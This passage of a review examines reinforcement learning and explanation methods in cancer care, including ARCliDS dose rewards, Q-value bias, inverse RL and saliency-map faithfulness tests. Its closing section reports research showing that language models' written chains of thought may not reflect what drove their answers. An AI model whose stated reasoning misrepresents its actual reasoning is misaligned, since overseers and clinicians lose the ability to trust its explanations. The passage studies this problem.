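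When local treatment, which suits some precancerous lesions, was then added as an option, thresholds clearly performed best. Of the 307 lesions that needed treatment, the unadjusted classifier mismanaged 21.8 per cent (about 67), the reinforcement learner 13.4 per cent (about 41) and the thresholds 5.2 per cent (about 16). These figures exclude harmless lesions, and a low threshold can catch more cancers simply by sending more people for unnecessary treatment. Even so, a hospital would need a good reason to install a second black box when a few readable cut-offs miss fewer cancers.

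Reinforcement learning did better when the decisions for one patient depended on each other. In the last scenario, 524 high-risk patients had 7,375 lesions, of which 55 were early melanomas. The learner received all of a patient's lesions as one series and was trained to maximize the total reward for that patient. It would have removed 34 of the melanomas and monitored another 11, while the standard thresholds would have removed 14. More cautious thresholds would have removed 27, but 98 patients would then have lost more than three harmless lesions each, compared with 23 patients under the reinforcement learner. However, the learner would also have monitored 3,045 harmless lesions, which would have required a lot of follow-up.

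Part of this advantage may come from the training data. The researchers trained the learner on other patients from the same collection, but applied the thresholds to a classifier trained on different images. Barata and colleagues say that reinforcement learning is not necessarily the best way to bring doctors' preferences into a diagnostic system.

### How ARCliDS arrives at a dose

The dermatologists' rewards depended on diagnoses that someone had already established. In radiotherapy the reward usually depends on TCP and NTCP, which are predictions, so a clinician has to judge the predictions as well as the reward. ARCliDS, the system for lung and liver cancer, shows how much difference they can make. Niraula, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *A clinical decision support system for AI-assisted decision-making in response-adaptive radiotherapy (ARCliDS)*, built it from two main parts:

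- **An outcome model** takes the patient's state partway through treatment and a proposed dose, and estimates TCP and NTCP.
- **A decision network**, which is a deep Q-network, recommends the dose with the highest Q-value.

The lung patients had 30 daily sessions, and the system recommends a dose of 1.5 to 4 Gy for each of the last ten or so. The liver patients had three much larger doses and then a month's break, and some then had two more. For those two sessions, the system can recommend anything from 1 to 15 Gy. The state has 13 variables for each disease. For lung cancer, they include the tumour's volume on a PET scan, immune signalling proteins in the blood, three genetic variants and the doses that the tumour and lungs have absorbed.

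Clinical trials supplied 117 lung patients and 292 liver patients, but only 67 and 71, respectively, had the detailed data the system needs. To get more training cases, Niraula and colleagues used a generative network to produce 10,000 synthetic patients. They trained five decision networks, each on 4,000 of these patients, and ARCliDS reports the average of the five recommendations.

The 10,000 synthetic patients can make the evidence seem larger than it is. Each one is a set of plausible measurements with no outcome. The outcome model predicts what each dose would do, so everything the decision network learns about the effects of radiation comes from 67 or 71 real people and the developers' assumptions. Niraula and colleagues say that synthetic patients spread evenly across all possible measurements would in principle have worked just as well, but would have required more computation.

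The basic reward is

r = TCP × (1 − NTCP)

which is the chance of controlling the tumour without a complication, if the two are independent. The system adds 1 point if TCP is above 0.50 and NTCP is below 0.50. It adds 2 points instead if the dose meets a stricter goal, which for lung cancer is a TCP above 0.70 and an NTCP below 0.172.

This reward contains at least two judgements that an oncologist might reject. The basic formula gives zero whenever a complication is certain, whatever happens to the tumour. For lung patients the complication is pneumonitis, an inflammation of the lungs. A patient with pneumonitis therefore scores zero whether the tumour is controlled or growing, though few patients would see those outcomes as equal.

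The bonus points have a larger effect. Since r can't exceed 1, any dose that meets the strict goal outscores every dose that meets only the loose one. Suppose one dose gives a lung patient a TCP of 0.71 and an NTCP of 0.17, for a reward of 2.59. Another gives 0.85 and 0.18, for a reward of 1.70. The system recommends the first, giving up 14 percentage points of tumour control to avoid one percentage point of complications. *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* (Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues, 2025) explains that the strict goal reflects the lung trial's targets for its patients as a group. The reward applies it to each patient separately, including those for whom no dose can meet it.

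### Dose-response curves that went the wrong way

For a given patient, the outcome model produces two curves showing how tumor control probability (TCP) and normal tissue complication probability (NTCP) change with the dose. Both should rise as the dose increases, but in the first version of ARCliDS, where a single neural network produced each curve, some did not. A decision network trained on a falling complication curve could recommend more radiation to avoid harm.

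The patient records help explain this mistake. Niraula and colleagues report that most liver patients with a bad outcome had received a lower dose in the final sessions than those with a good outcome. The patients whose livers absorbed the most radiation had no liver toxicity, while some patients with poor liver function were at risk from much smaller doses. A network trained on only 71 patients can easily learn this pattern as an effect of the dose.

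The researchers corrected the curves by forcing them into an S-shaped formula. In its usual rising form it is

p = 1 / (1 + e^((μ − g)/T))

where p is TCP or NTCP, and g is the dose absorbed by the tumour or the healthy organ. At a dose of μ the probability is one half, and T sets how gradually the curve rises. Two networks now work out μ and T from the patient's variables. As long as T is positive, a higher dose can't lower p.

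This fixes the direction of the curve, but its position and steepness still come from the data. The correction did not clearly improve the predictions. On the ranking measure, where guessing scores 0.5, the score for lung complications rose from 0.73 to 0.79 and the score for liver complications fell from 0.81 to 0.68. Both changes are small compared with the variation between test runs. Radiation biology is the main support for the corrected shape and a good reason to use it. But because the developers built in the smooth, rising shape, it does not show a clinician that the model has learned the patient's response correctly.

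### A flat curve and narrow error bars

The liver model had almost no treatment failures to learn from, which was a different problem and one that the S-shaped formula could not solve. Niraula and colleagues (2025) report that 95 of 99 liver patients had local control, meaning that the tumour did not grow back at the treated site. The 2023 paper reports a single failure in the group that received adaptive treatment. The model predicted a high TCP for every patient and barely changed that prediction across the dose range.

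A flat TCP curve could mean that extra radiation adds little for these patients, or that the data contain too few failures to show what it adds. The curve would look the same in either case. One doctor in the 2025 study remarked that, with TCP nearly identical at every dose, leaving out the last two sessions seemed like an option. That is a reasonable reading of the curve, but four failures in 99 patients can't establish it. The flat curve also affects the recommendation, because if TCP hardly changes, the basic reward depends almost entirely on NTCP and is highest at the lowest doses.

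Other doctors questioned the lung curves, in which complications rose very little over a wide range of doses and the error bars were small. ARCliDS calculates its error bars from the differences between five models. The models were trained on the same patients' data and differ mainly in their random starting weights, so all five can produce the same wrong slope. The error bars would be large if the model were unstable, but they could easily be small even if there were too few patients, which is the more likely problem here.

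### Why a Q-value is not a measure of confidence

ARCliDS turns these predictions into Q-values, which estimate how much reward will follow a dose. Niraula and colleagues suggest reading the Q-value qualitatively as the AI's confidence in its recommendation. This is an easy mistake to make, but a Q-value does not measure how sure anyone should be that the recommended dose is the best one.

Suppose a hypothetical lung cancer patient has a large, resistant tumour. The best dose has a Q-value of 0.30 and no other dose exceeds 0.10. A second hypothetical patient has a small tumour that responds well, and every dose has a Q-value between 2.58 and 2.60. If the estimates are accurate, the choice of dose is clear for the first patient and hardly matters for the second. Someone who read the Q-values as confidence would conclude the opposite, because the second patient's values are much higher.

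A Q-value is not a probability either. ARCliDS rewards can be as high as 3, and multiplying all of them by ten would make every Q-value ten times larger without changing the recommendations. The dermatologists in Barata's study saw percentages, which were presumably converted from the network's Q-values. If so, they reflect the penalties in the reward table as well as the chance of each diagnosis, and 40 per cent for melanoma might not mean that four in ten such lesions are melanomas.

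The gap between the highest Q-value and the next highest is more useful, since it estimates how much reward the patient would lose by taking the second-ranked treatment. But it doesn't show how accurate either Q-value is.

### Why Q-values tend to be too high

The learning formula also biases Q-values upward. It values this month's treatment using the highest Q-value available at the next visit, and the highest of several uncertain estimates is likely to be too high.

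Suppose four doses would each be worth 0.60 to a patient at the next visit, and the network's estimates are 0.50, 0.57, 0.63 and 0.70. The estimates are right on average, but the formula uses the highest, 0.70. With γ = 0.9, that makes this month's value 0.09 too high. The inflated value is then used to calculate the value for the month before, and so on back to the start of treatment.

van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, give a formula for a simple case. If *m* actions are equally good and the errors are independent and spread evenly between −ε and +ε, the highest estimate will on average be too high by

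ε × (m − 1)/(m + 1)

With errors of up to 0.1, the expected overestimate is 0.033 for two actions and 0.082 for ten. A system that chooses among many drug combinations will therefore tend to overestimate more than one that can only treat or pause.

Inflated Q-values can change which action ranks first, because in practice the errors are larger for some patients and treatments than for others. Inflation would do little harm if it raised every Q-value equally, since the ranking would stay the same. van Hasselt and colleagues show that a flexible model can fit all its data exactly and still be very inaccurate between the data points, which leads to even higher overestimates. In oncology this could favour a treatment that few similar patients have received, because its estimate could have the largest error.

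The researchers found the same problem in networks that play Atari video games. The networks often predicted values far higher than the scores they went on to earn. In two games with extreme overestimates, the network's scores fell as the overestimates began. These games have no randomness, so patients would presumably be harder to predict.

van Hasselt and colleagues propose a remedy called Double DQN, in which one network picks the best next action and a separate, older copy of it estimates that action's value. An error that makes an action look good to the first network is then less likely to affect the second. Their estimates became much more accurate and their scores improved, though *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the remedy as only partial.

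ARCliDS uses Double DQN, but overestimation is less of a problem there anyway because its training treats the choice of dose as a single step, with no next visit whose value could be inflated. The Q-value of the recommended dose may still be somewhat too high, because the system picks the highest of several estimates. A doctor should be much more cautious about reading the Q-value as a forecast when a system plans a year of monthly treatments.

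### Can past decisions reveal what doctors value?

Developers can try to infer a reward from doctors' past decisions instead of writing one themselves. *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* explains that this is appealing because, although doctors may be able to list what matters in intensive care, it is hard to state exactly how they trade one thing against another. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward under which the doctors' recorded decisions would have been the best ones. A clinician might hope that the result shows what good doctors are aiming for.

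The dose example shows the first difficulty. If an oncologist chooses 2 Gy over 3 Gy, we learn only that λ is above 1. It could be 1.1 or 50. Suppose the same oncologist chooses the higher dose for another patient, for whom it adds 0.20 to TCP and 0.05 to NTCP. Then λ must be below 4. More decisions would narrow the range further, but only because we assumed that the reward has the form TCP − λ × NTCP.

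Without such an assumption, very different rewards can fit the same decisions. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an extreme case. If every action earns the same reward, all behaviour is equally good, so this reward fits whatever the doctors did without explaining it.

A less obvious case involves adding a term to each reward:

new reward = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

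Here Φ (phi) can be any function that assigns a number to each state, s is the present state and s′ is the next. Researchers call this potential shaping. In the treat-or-pause example, suppose Φ is 0.3 for the patient's present tumour, 0.4 for the smaller tumour after a month on the drug and 0.2 for the larger one after a pause. With γ = 0.9, the figures change as follows.

| | Give the drug | Pause the drug |
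|---|---|---|
| Original reward this month | −0.10 | 0 |
| New reward this month | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| Original value of the next visit | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| New value of the next visit | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Original Q-value | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| New Q-value | 0.32 | 0.33 |

The original reward penalizes the month on the drug more than the pause, and the new reward does the reverse. A doctor who read only the monthly rewards would draw opposite conclusions from the two versions about what the system is trained to avoid, yet both recommend a pause by the same margin of 0.01.

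This happens because the added terms cancel over the course of treatment. Each visit adds γΦ for the next state, and the next visit subtracts it. If Φ is zero at the end, only −Φ for the patient's starting state remains, and no choice of treatment can change that. Every Q-value at a given visit therefore shifts by the same amount, here 0.3.

More records would not remove this ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that even perfect information about the best behaviour is not enough to recover the reward. They show that, for experts who choose better actions more often but not always, the reward could be recovered up to a constant if the same experts, with the same goals, acted under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. Hospital records rarely meet either condition. *Fast Rates for Inverse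 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that behaviour also does not determine the reward for situations and actions that never occur. If no doctor in the records ever gave a certain combination of drugs, the records can't show how bad the doctors thought it was.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that potential shaping, even combined with multiplying all rewards by a positive number, does not change the ranking of whole courses of treatment that begin from the same starting point. An inferred reward may therefore be good enough for choosing treatments and still misrepresent what doctors care about.

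Clinicians also make mistakes and disagree with one another. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* states that the method assumes clinicians' behaviour follows one coherent reward. Eckardt and colleagues warn that when experts disagree, the learned reward can misrepresent them, which may lead to poor performance and safety problems.

Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Imitator*, try to handle imperfect decisions in data on sepsis and diabetes. They use clinical criteria to identify clearly bad decisions, train policies at three levels of quality, and fit a reward that reflects the differences between them. They acknowledge that several rewards could explain the same behaviour and that their method finds one of them. Setting the criteria for a clearly bad decision requires medical judgement, so the developers' values enter here too, where a clinician is less likely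 to look for them.

### What a clinician can check

A written reward is the easiest part of the system to examine. Clinicians can ask whether the dermatologists' table penalises an unnecessary excision enough, or whether the ARCliDS bonus should outweigh 14 percentage points of tumour control. Patients could ask too. Barata and colleagues included only doctors' preferences but suggest that doctors and patients write future tables together. The effects of changing the table are harder to predict. The researchers had to retrain the network for each new table, and the changes they tried made little difference or made the results worse.

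A clinician can check whether the curves rise with the dose, whether they are implausibly flat, and how many treatment failures and complications the model learned from. That number may be the most informative, but the clinician has to look it up in the published papers.

ARCliDS also lets a clinician check the recommended dose against the reward, which many systems do not. Its screen plots TCP and NTCP for the whole range of doses, coloured by reward, with the recommended dose marked. Because the system plans only one step, the recommended dose should be at or near the highest reward. If it isn't, the decision network may have learned badly, or averaging the five recommendations may have produced a dose that none of them chose. In a system that plans many visits, such a plot cannot show most of the reward, because it lies in the future.

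The clinician still can't see why the model put this patient's curve where it did. ARCliDS shows how the patient's values for the 13 variables compare with those of other patients, so a doctor can see that a blood protein is unusually high, but not whether that protein affected the complication curve or by how much.

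## Do the explanations shown with a recommendation match how it was made?

The ARCliDS screen does not show which of a patient's measurements affected the recommended dose. Developers try to fill such gaps with post-hoc explanations, most of which take one of three forms. A heat map colours the parts of an image that had the most influence. A feature score gives each variable a number for its share of the result. A counterfactual describes a change in the patient that would have led to a different recommendation.

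An oncologist can judge whether an explanation is plausible by comparing it with what a colleague might say, but no one can tell from the explanation alone how *faithful* it is, meaning how closely it matches what the model computed. A heat map may cover the tumour only because the tumour is the brightest thing on the scan. Another may look absurd because it marks a label in the corner of the image, yet be faithful because the network did respond to the label.

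### How a program produces an explanation

The simplest heat map shows how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Grad-CAM, one of the most common methods, instead uses one of the network's last layers. This layer has many small grids, each responding to a different pattern in the image. Grad-CAM weights each grid by its influence on the output, adds the grids together and keeps the positive values. The map is coarse because the program stretches a small grid over the whole image. Other methods cover or blur part of the image and measure the change in the output, which can be the Q-values if the model is a Q-network.

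LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many altered copies of one case, runs the network on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Copies closer to the original count more in the fit. In *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, da Silva (2026) used 10,000 altered copies of each image, with different parts blacked out.

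The invented dosing rule from earlier, 100 + 5 × *m* × (6 − *t*), shows what "local" means here. For a patient two months into treatment, LIME would show that each one-point rise in the tumour marker raises the dose by about 20 mg. For a patient ten months in, it would show that each one-point rise lowers the dose by about 20 mg. Both explanations are right, but the oncologist couldn't learn from either one alone that time on the drug reverses the marker's effect.

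SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a method from game theory for dividing a payment among people who earned it together. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology*, report that SHAP is the dominant explanation method in recent studies of cancer patients' records, where it is usually applied to models built from decision trees. The same calculation can also be applied to a Q-value.

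Suppose a network gives pausing a drug a Q-value of 0.8 for a patient with a low tumour marker and a small tumour volume. The Q-value would be 0.2 with neither variable known, 0.5 with only the marker known, and 0.3 with only the volume known. The amount each variable adds depends on which one becomes known first, so SHAP averages that amount over both orders.

| Order | Marker adds | Volume adds |
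|---|---|---|
| Marker first | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Volume first | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.2 |

SHAP gives the marker a score of 0.4 and the volume a score of 0.2. The scores add up to the whole rise from 0.2 to 0.8, which is the main attraction of the method. However, the scores don't show the interaction between the two variables. The marker alone adds 0.3 and the volume alone adds 0.1, but together they add 0.6. SHAP splits the extra 0.2 equally between them, so an oncologist who sees only the scores can't tell that the variables matter more in combination.

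A network also cannot run with an input missing, so to treat the marker as unknown, the program fills in values from other patients and averages the results. The starting value of 0.2 is therefore the average for a reference group, and the scores explain how this patient differs from that group. A developer who chose a sicker reference group would get different scores for the same patient and network.

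The number of combinations doubles with each added variable. There would be 8,192 to evaluate for the 13 variables in ARCliDS, and more than a billion for 30 variables. Most programs therefore estimate the scores from a sample or use a shortcut suited to one type of model.

A counterfactual program searches for a small change to the input that alters the output. Yang and Liu sketch one for bowel cancer recurrence that would show the doctor how much lower the predicted risk would be if the patient's ratio of neutrophils to lymphocytes (two types of white blood cell) were lower. A clear advantage of this kind of explanation is that anyone can check it by entering the altered patient data into the system and seeing whether the output changes as described.

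Many counterfactuals may be true at once. When pausing scores only 0.01 higher than treating, a slightly larger tumour might reverse the recommendation, and so might a slightly higher marker. The search program's settings then determine which counterfactual the oncologist sees. A counterfactual may also describe a medically impossible patient, such as one with a much larger tumour but no change in the marker, and the network's output for such a patient means little.

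### What a feature score leaves out

A score of 0.4 for the marker describes the network and does not mean that lowering the marker would help the patient. In the heart study by Simon and colleagues, a high score for potassium would have been a poor reason to withhold it, since doctors were probably giving it to patients already at risk. Counterfactual explanations are even easier to misread this way, because "if the ratio had been lower" sounds like advice to lower it.

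The scores also leave out later treatment. They divide the Q-value among today's measurements, although most of that value may come from future visits. An oncologist would want to know whether pausing treatment has a high Q-value because it is expected to reduce side effects or to keep the tumour sensitive to the drug for longer.

Reward decomposition can answer part of that question. The developers train a separate Q-value for each component of the reward and then add them up. In the treat-or-pause example, suppose giving the drug scores 0.80 for tumour control and −0.18 for side effects, while pausing scores 0.70 and −0.07. The totals are still 0.62 and 0.63, but the oncologist can now see that pausing scores 0.10 worse on tumour control and 0.11 better on side effects. Both figures are still the network's forecasts, and are prone to the same errors as other Q-values.

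Finally, a score for the recommended action does not explain why the algorithm ranked the alternative lower. Suppose SHAP also divides up the Q-value for giving the drug to the patient above.

| | Pause the drug | Give the drug | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference group | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| Marker | 0.40 | 0.42 | −0.02 |
| Tumour volume | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Q-value | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

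The marker has the largest score for pausing, but it raises the value of both options by almost the same amount, because patients with a low marker tend to do well either way. The small tumour makes pausing the better choice. An oncologist who wanted to give the drug and saw only the first column would argue about the marker instead of the tumour's size.

A developer can avoid this by explaining the difference between two actions. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) applies a similar idea to pathology slides, looking for features that separate one class from the others. For a treatment policy, this takes little extra calculation, since the Shapley scores for the difference between two actions are the differences between each action's scores.

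### An explanation of a radiotherapy planning agent

Abrar, Jia and Chi (2025), in *New Insights into Automatic Treatment Planning for Cancer Radiotherapy*, applied feature scores to a deep reinforcement learning agent that plans radiotherapy for prostate cancer. They believe this is the first use of explainable AI in automatic treatment planning. The agent adjusts the settings of a planning program, including how heavily the program weighs the target, the bladder and the rectum, and how much dose each may receive. Each of the agent's 18 actions raises or lowers one setting by a fixed amount. After each adjustment, the program makes a new plan, and the agent adjusts the settings again based on the result.

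The agent takes in each plan as 300 numbers that make up a dose–volume histogram, a set of curves showing what share of each organ receives at least a given dose. The histogram does not show the current settings, so the agent also has a memory of earlier steps, held in two lists of 32 numbers. It learned from a single patient's case.

Abrar and colleagues used a method called integrated gradients. It compares the real input with a baseline, here a histogram and memory filled with zeros, and follows the network's output as the input changes gradually from one to the other. The score of input *i* is

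(xᵢ − bᵢ) × the average slope of the output with respect to xᵢ along the way

where x is the real input and b is the baseline. As with SHAP, the scores add up to the change in the output. With zeros as input, the agent gave its 18 actions nearly equal probabilities, which would be about 0.06 each. If the real plan raised one action to 0.40, the scores for that action would add up to 0.34.

In one example, the plan gave too much radiation to the rectum. Before training, the rectum's curve contributed almost nothing to the agent's leading action. In a later version, the part of the curve that broke the dose limit raised that action's probability. Abrar and colleagues conclude that the agent had learned to find and respond to violations of the dose limits.

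They then compared six versions of the agent, saved between 100,000 and 200,000 training steps, on 39 patient cases. Each version planned every case five times, making 195 plans. All six brought the average plan close to the maximum score of 9, but some were faster and more reliable than others.

| Training steps | Plans with full score (of 195) | Average adjustments for those plans |
|---|---|---|
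| 100,000 | 143 | 22.4 |
| 120,500 | 176 | 18.0 |
| 140,000 | 190 | 16.0 |
| 160,000 | 191 | 13.7 |
| 180,000 | 177 | 12.2 |
| 200,000 | 185 | 14.0 |

The researchers also measured whether the organs with high scores were the ones where the action reduced a dose violation. This alignment rose from about 0.25 in the earliest versions to about 0.5 in the last three, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

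The agent often lowered the weight on the rectum when the target was receiving too much dose, and in later versions also when the bladder was close to its limit. The planning program uses only the relative weights, so lowering one strengthens the other two, which explains an action that looks wrong at first. A physicist could learn this from the agent and check it. The settings also showed that the versions after 180,000 and 200,000 steps relied heavily on raising the target's weight, which needed few adjustments but suited fewer patients.

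Much of that understanding came from the settings and the finished plans, which anyone can inspect without an explanation method. The scores are weaker evidence, because an alignment of 0.5 is moderate and alignment measures whether the highlighted organs are sensible, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. Abrar and colleagues did not test whether altering the highlighted parts of the curves would change the agent's action.

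After further training, the baseline input of zeros no longer produced equal probabilities, so the scores for later versions relied on a biased comparison. Abrar and colleagues acknowledge this but expect the overall trends to hold. The scores also counted the agent's memory as an influence on its choices, but nobody knows what the memory's 64 numbers represent. A planner who asked why the agent had chosen an action might therefore learn only that something in its memory favoured it.

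### Replacing the network with a random one

If an explanation describes what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is erased. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. At each stage they produced new heat maps and compared them with the originals.

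When no learned weights were left, simple gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed, as they should, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced nearly the same maps as before. In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels before training, so that the network could only memorise them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the picture. An ordinary edge detector, which finds outlines and involves no training, produced maps much like those of Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM.

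After the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network, the integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, so a viewer could easily have thought that the explanation still worked. But whether a given pixel counted for or against the answer became essentially random almost at once. The outline remained partly because the formula multiplies the slope by the distance from the baseline, so with a baseline of zero, large input values tend to get large scores whatever the network has learned.

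This matters for the radiotherapy agent, whose baseline was also zero. Abrar and colleagues kept the signs of the scores, and their comparison with an untrained agent resembles a randomised control. But they show that comparison for one plan and do not report it across all 39 cases. Even if the maps passed this test in every case, that would rule out only one kind of failure, because a map can depend on the learned weights and still mark the wrong region.

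*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) uses the randomised network as one of several controls for testing heat maps on mammograms. Another control is a filter that uses no classifier and marks small spots that stand out from their surroundings. If both the heat maps and the filter work worse for one group of patients, the images may be the cause. Another control fills in the lesion with surrounding tissue and measures how far the classifier's score drops, then does the same to up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. Without that comparison, a heat map that misses the lesion could be wrong, or it could accurately show that the classifier ignores the lesion.

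### Moving the objects in a game

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested heat maps on reinforcement learning agents by changing the agents' environment. They first reviewed how other researchers had used such maps and found, in 11 papers, 46 claims about what an agent was doing. Only three of the claims came with more direct experimental evidence.

In the video game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Skilled agents often open a tunnel through the bricks and send the ball behind the wall. The heat map is bright at the tunnel, which led to the popular claim that the agent has learned to aim at it. Atrey and colleagues tested this claim by moving the whole pattern of bricks sideways. If the claim were right, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel. Instead, its intensity changed with the tunnel's position on the screen,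 and it did not reappear in the same form even when the researchers moved the ball and paddle to match.

In Amidar, a maze game, the saliency maps highlighted the displayed score. The researchers froze the score, reset it at intervals, replaced it with random numbers or made it count down. These changes worsened the agent's play by different amounts, but the maps hardly changed. The agent evidently responded to the score, so the maps correctly highlighted it, but they didn't show how the agent was using the score or when that use had begun to harm its play.

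The researchers also found no sign that the agent paid more attention to enemies as they approached, although people who watched the game had thought it did. Over 1,000 frames, an enemy's brightness on the map had no consistent relation to its distance, and moving the enemies nearer or farther barely changed their brightness.

Atrey and colleagues recommend using heat maps to form hypotheses about an agent and experiments to test those hypotheses. Developers can test an explanation by moving a tumour in a simulation, which nobody can do in a real patient. The radiotherapy agent works entirely inside a planning program, so developers could move a dose violation from the rectum to the bladder and see whether the agent's actions changed accordingly.

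### When two explanations of one patient disagree

Suppose a network's Q-value depends only on tumour volume and not on a blood marker, though the two always rise and fall together in the training data. The Q-value is 0.8 for the present patient and averages 0.2 for the reference group.

One version of SHAP fills in an unknown variable with values drawn from any patient in the reference group. It gives the volume 0.6 and the marker nothing, which correctly reflects the network, but it does so by testing impossible patients who have a large tumour and the marker of a small one. A second version, conditional SHAP, fills in only values that fit what is already known. Because the marker reveals the volume, knowing either one is enough to reach 0.8, so each variable gets 0.3. This avoids impossible patients, but it would lead the oncologist to think the network relied on a marker it never used.

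Both versions are arithmetically correct. Yang and Liu suggest grouping variables that move together and using conditional SHAP where possible. If the aim is to describe the network, grouping is the safer of the two, because both versions give tumour volume and the marker a combined score of 0.6. Yang and Liu also warn that scores can vary a good deal when developers retrain on a slightly different sample, especially for rare outcomes, and recommend showing a margin of error beside each score. Because of this variation, a patient's explanation might depend on which other patients were in the data.

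Explanation methods also disagree with one another about images. da Silva compared heat maps from several methods, including LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, on three networks that detect breast cancer in images of lymph nodes. The overlap between pairs of maps averaged between 0.52 and 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0.52, two highlighted regions of equal size share about half their area.

Pathologists would find maps from GradCAM++, a refined version of Grad-CAM, the most convincing because they best matched the regions that experts had outlined. SHAP's maps were the most faithful to the network, but only by a small margin compared with the variation between results. When da Silva replaced the highlighted pixels with the image's average colour and measured the fall in the network's output, SHAP scored 0.61 and GradCAM++ scored 0.57. Da Silva proposes highlighting regions on which at least two of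 three methods agree, but the methods may also agree because they share a bias, such as a tendency to highlight dark, sharply outlined cell nuclei.

The comparison with pathologists was also limited to images of cancer that the network had classified correctly. It therefore does not show what the explanations look like when the network is wrong, which a doctor who rejects a recommendation most needs to know.

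### Faithfulness tests that depend on the method

Removal tests like da Silva's are the most common way to measure how faithful a heat map is. The program removes parts of the image, starting with those the map marks as most important. If the map is faithful, the network's confidence should drop quickly. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) showed that the result depends on how the program removes those parts.

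They used a network that sorts breast MRI scans into those with no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They replaced parts of each scan with black, white or the scan's lowest intensity, and also used attention masking, which makes the network skip those parts. The table gives the network's average confidence as the parts disappear, so a lower figure means a more faithful map.

| Method of removal | Random order | Gradient Attention Rollout | Grad-CAM |
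|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 |
| Lowest intensity | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

The two best heat maps hardly beat a random order when parts of the scan were removed with black patches, but the same maps on the same network were clearly better than random when attention masking was used instead. Poolpol and colleagues think that artificial black areas disturb the network because it has seen nothing like them, so its confidence falls whichever parts are removed first. A developer could therefore make a heat map look useless or useful by choosing the removal method. The network was right on only 57 per cent of the test scans, and the ranking might differ for a more accurate one.

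Pathologists have a similar problem with whole slides, which can contain thousands of small patches of tissue. Many networks give each patch an attention weight, and developers present the patches with the highest weights as the evidence for the diagnosis. *GCE-MIL* (Li and Su, 2026) tested this with nine types of network on nine datasets. Keeping only the highest-weighted patches lowered an accuracy score by 0.078 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing those patches instead changed the score by only 0.033.

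The networks may still have used the patches they appeared to rely on, because slides often contain the same evidence several times. In one set of breast slides, Li and Su found that about 73 per cent had at least two separate groups of patches that could each support the network's prediction alone. If a developer removes the group a network used, the network can still make the same prediction from another. Li and Su offer their own method as a remedy, so other researchers should repeat the comparison.

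*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends that developers run randomised-weight checks and removal tests, and check whether the maps stay stable across hospitals. These are sensible minimum requirements, but the tests are for networks that classify a single image. A removal test on a treatment policy would also have to track how a changed recommendation affects every later visit.

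### The case against explaining single recommendations

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, argue that hospitals should not rely on post-hoc explanations for decisions about individual patients. Even an accurate heat map shows only where the network responded, so the doctor has to guess what it responded to and will tend to assume it was what a doctor would have noticed there. If a map marks the edge of a lung tumour, the network may have responded to the tumour's irregular outline, its density or a fault in the scan.

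They accept that explanations can help developers find faults across many cases. For assurance about using a system on patients, they would rely on thorough performance testing, including at hospitals that did not supply the training data.

Some researchers propose measuring the quality of explanations and improving it. Da Silva acknowledges the argument that the promise of explanations for individual patients may be overstated. He presents his measurements as evidence on the question, but says they do not establish clinical usefulness, which would require a study with pathologists. Yang and Liu take a similar position for cancer records. They would test whether explanations match the model, stay stable and improve doctors' decisions, and they believe explanations could be useful when a recommendation departs from standard care. Rudin would instead replace the black box with a readable model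 that needs no separate explanation.

Relying on performance tests alone also has a practical problem. An oncologist cannot tell from an average across hospitals whether a particular patient is an exception, and this is usually what a disagreement with the system is about. Reliable explanations would help here. So far, the evidence supports Ghassemi and colleagues on individual patients, because the tests above show that a map can still look convincing after everything the network learned has been erased, and that measured faithfulness can depend on the colour of a patch. The radiotherapy study fits their view of what explanations are good for, since developers learned from it how an agent tended to behave across many plans.

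### Language models that write out their reasoning

A language model can explain a recommendation in ordinary sentences. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train many of these models to write a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. Each word or part of a word the model writes is an action, and the reward often depends on whether the final answer is correct. An oncologist who asks such a model about a treatment may receive an argument that reads as if a colleague had written it.

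Unlike a heat map, the text is part of the computation, because the model uses its earlier words to generate the next ones. But a reward for correct answers does not depend on whether the text includes everything that influenced the answer, so researchers have to test this separately.

One way to test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning is to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an early experiment on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or rephrased it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that models in such experiments could often still reach the correct answer, so at least some of the written steps were not needed.

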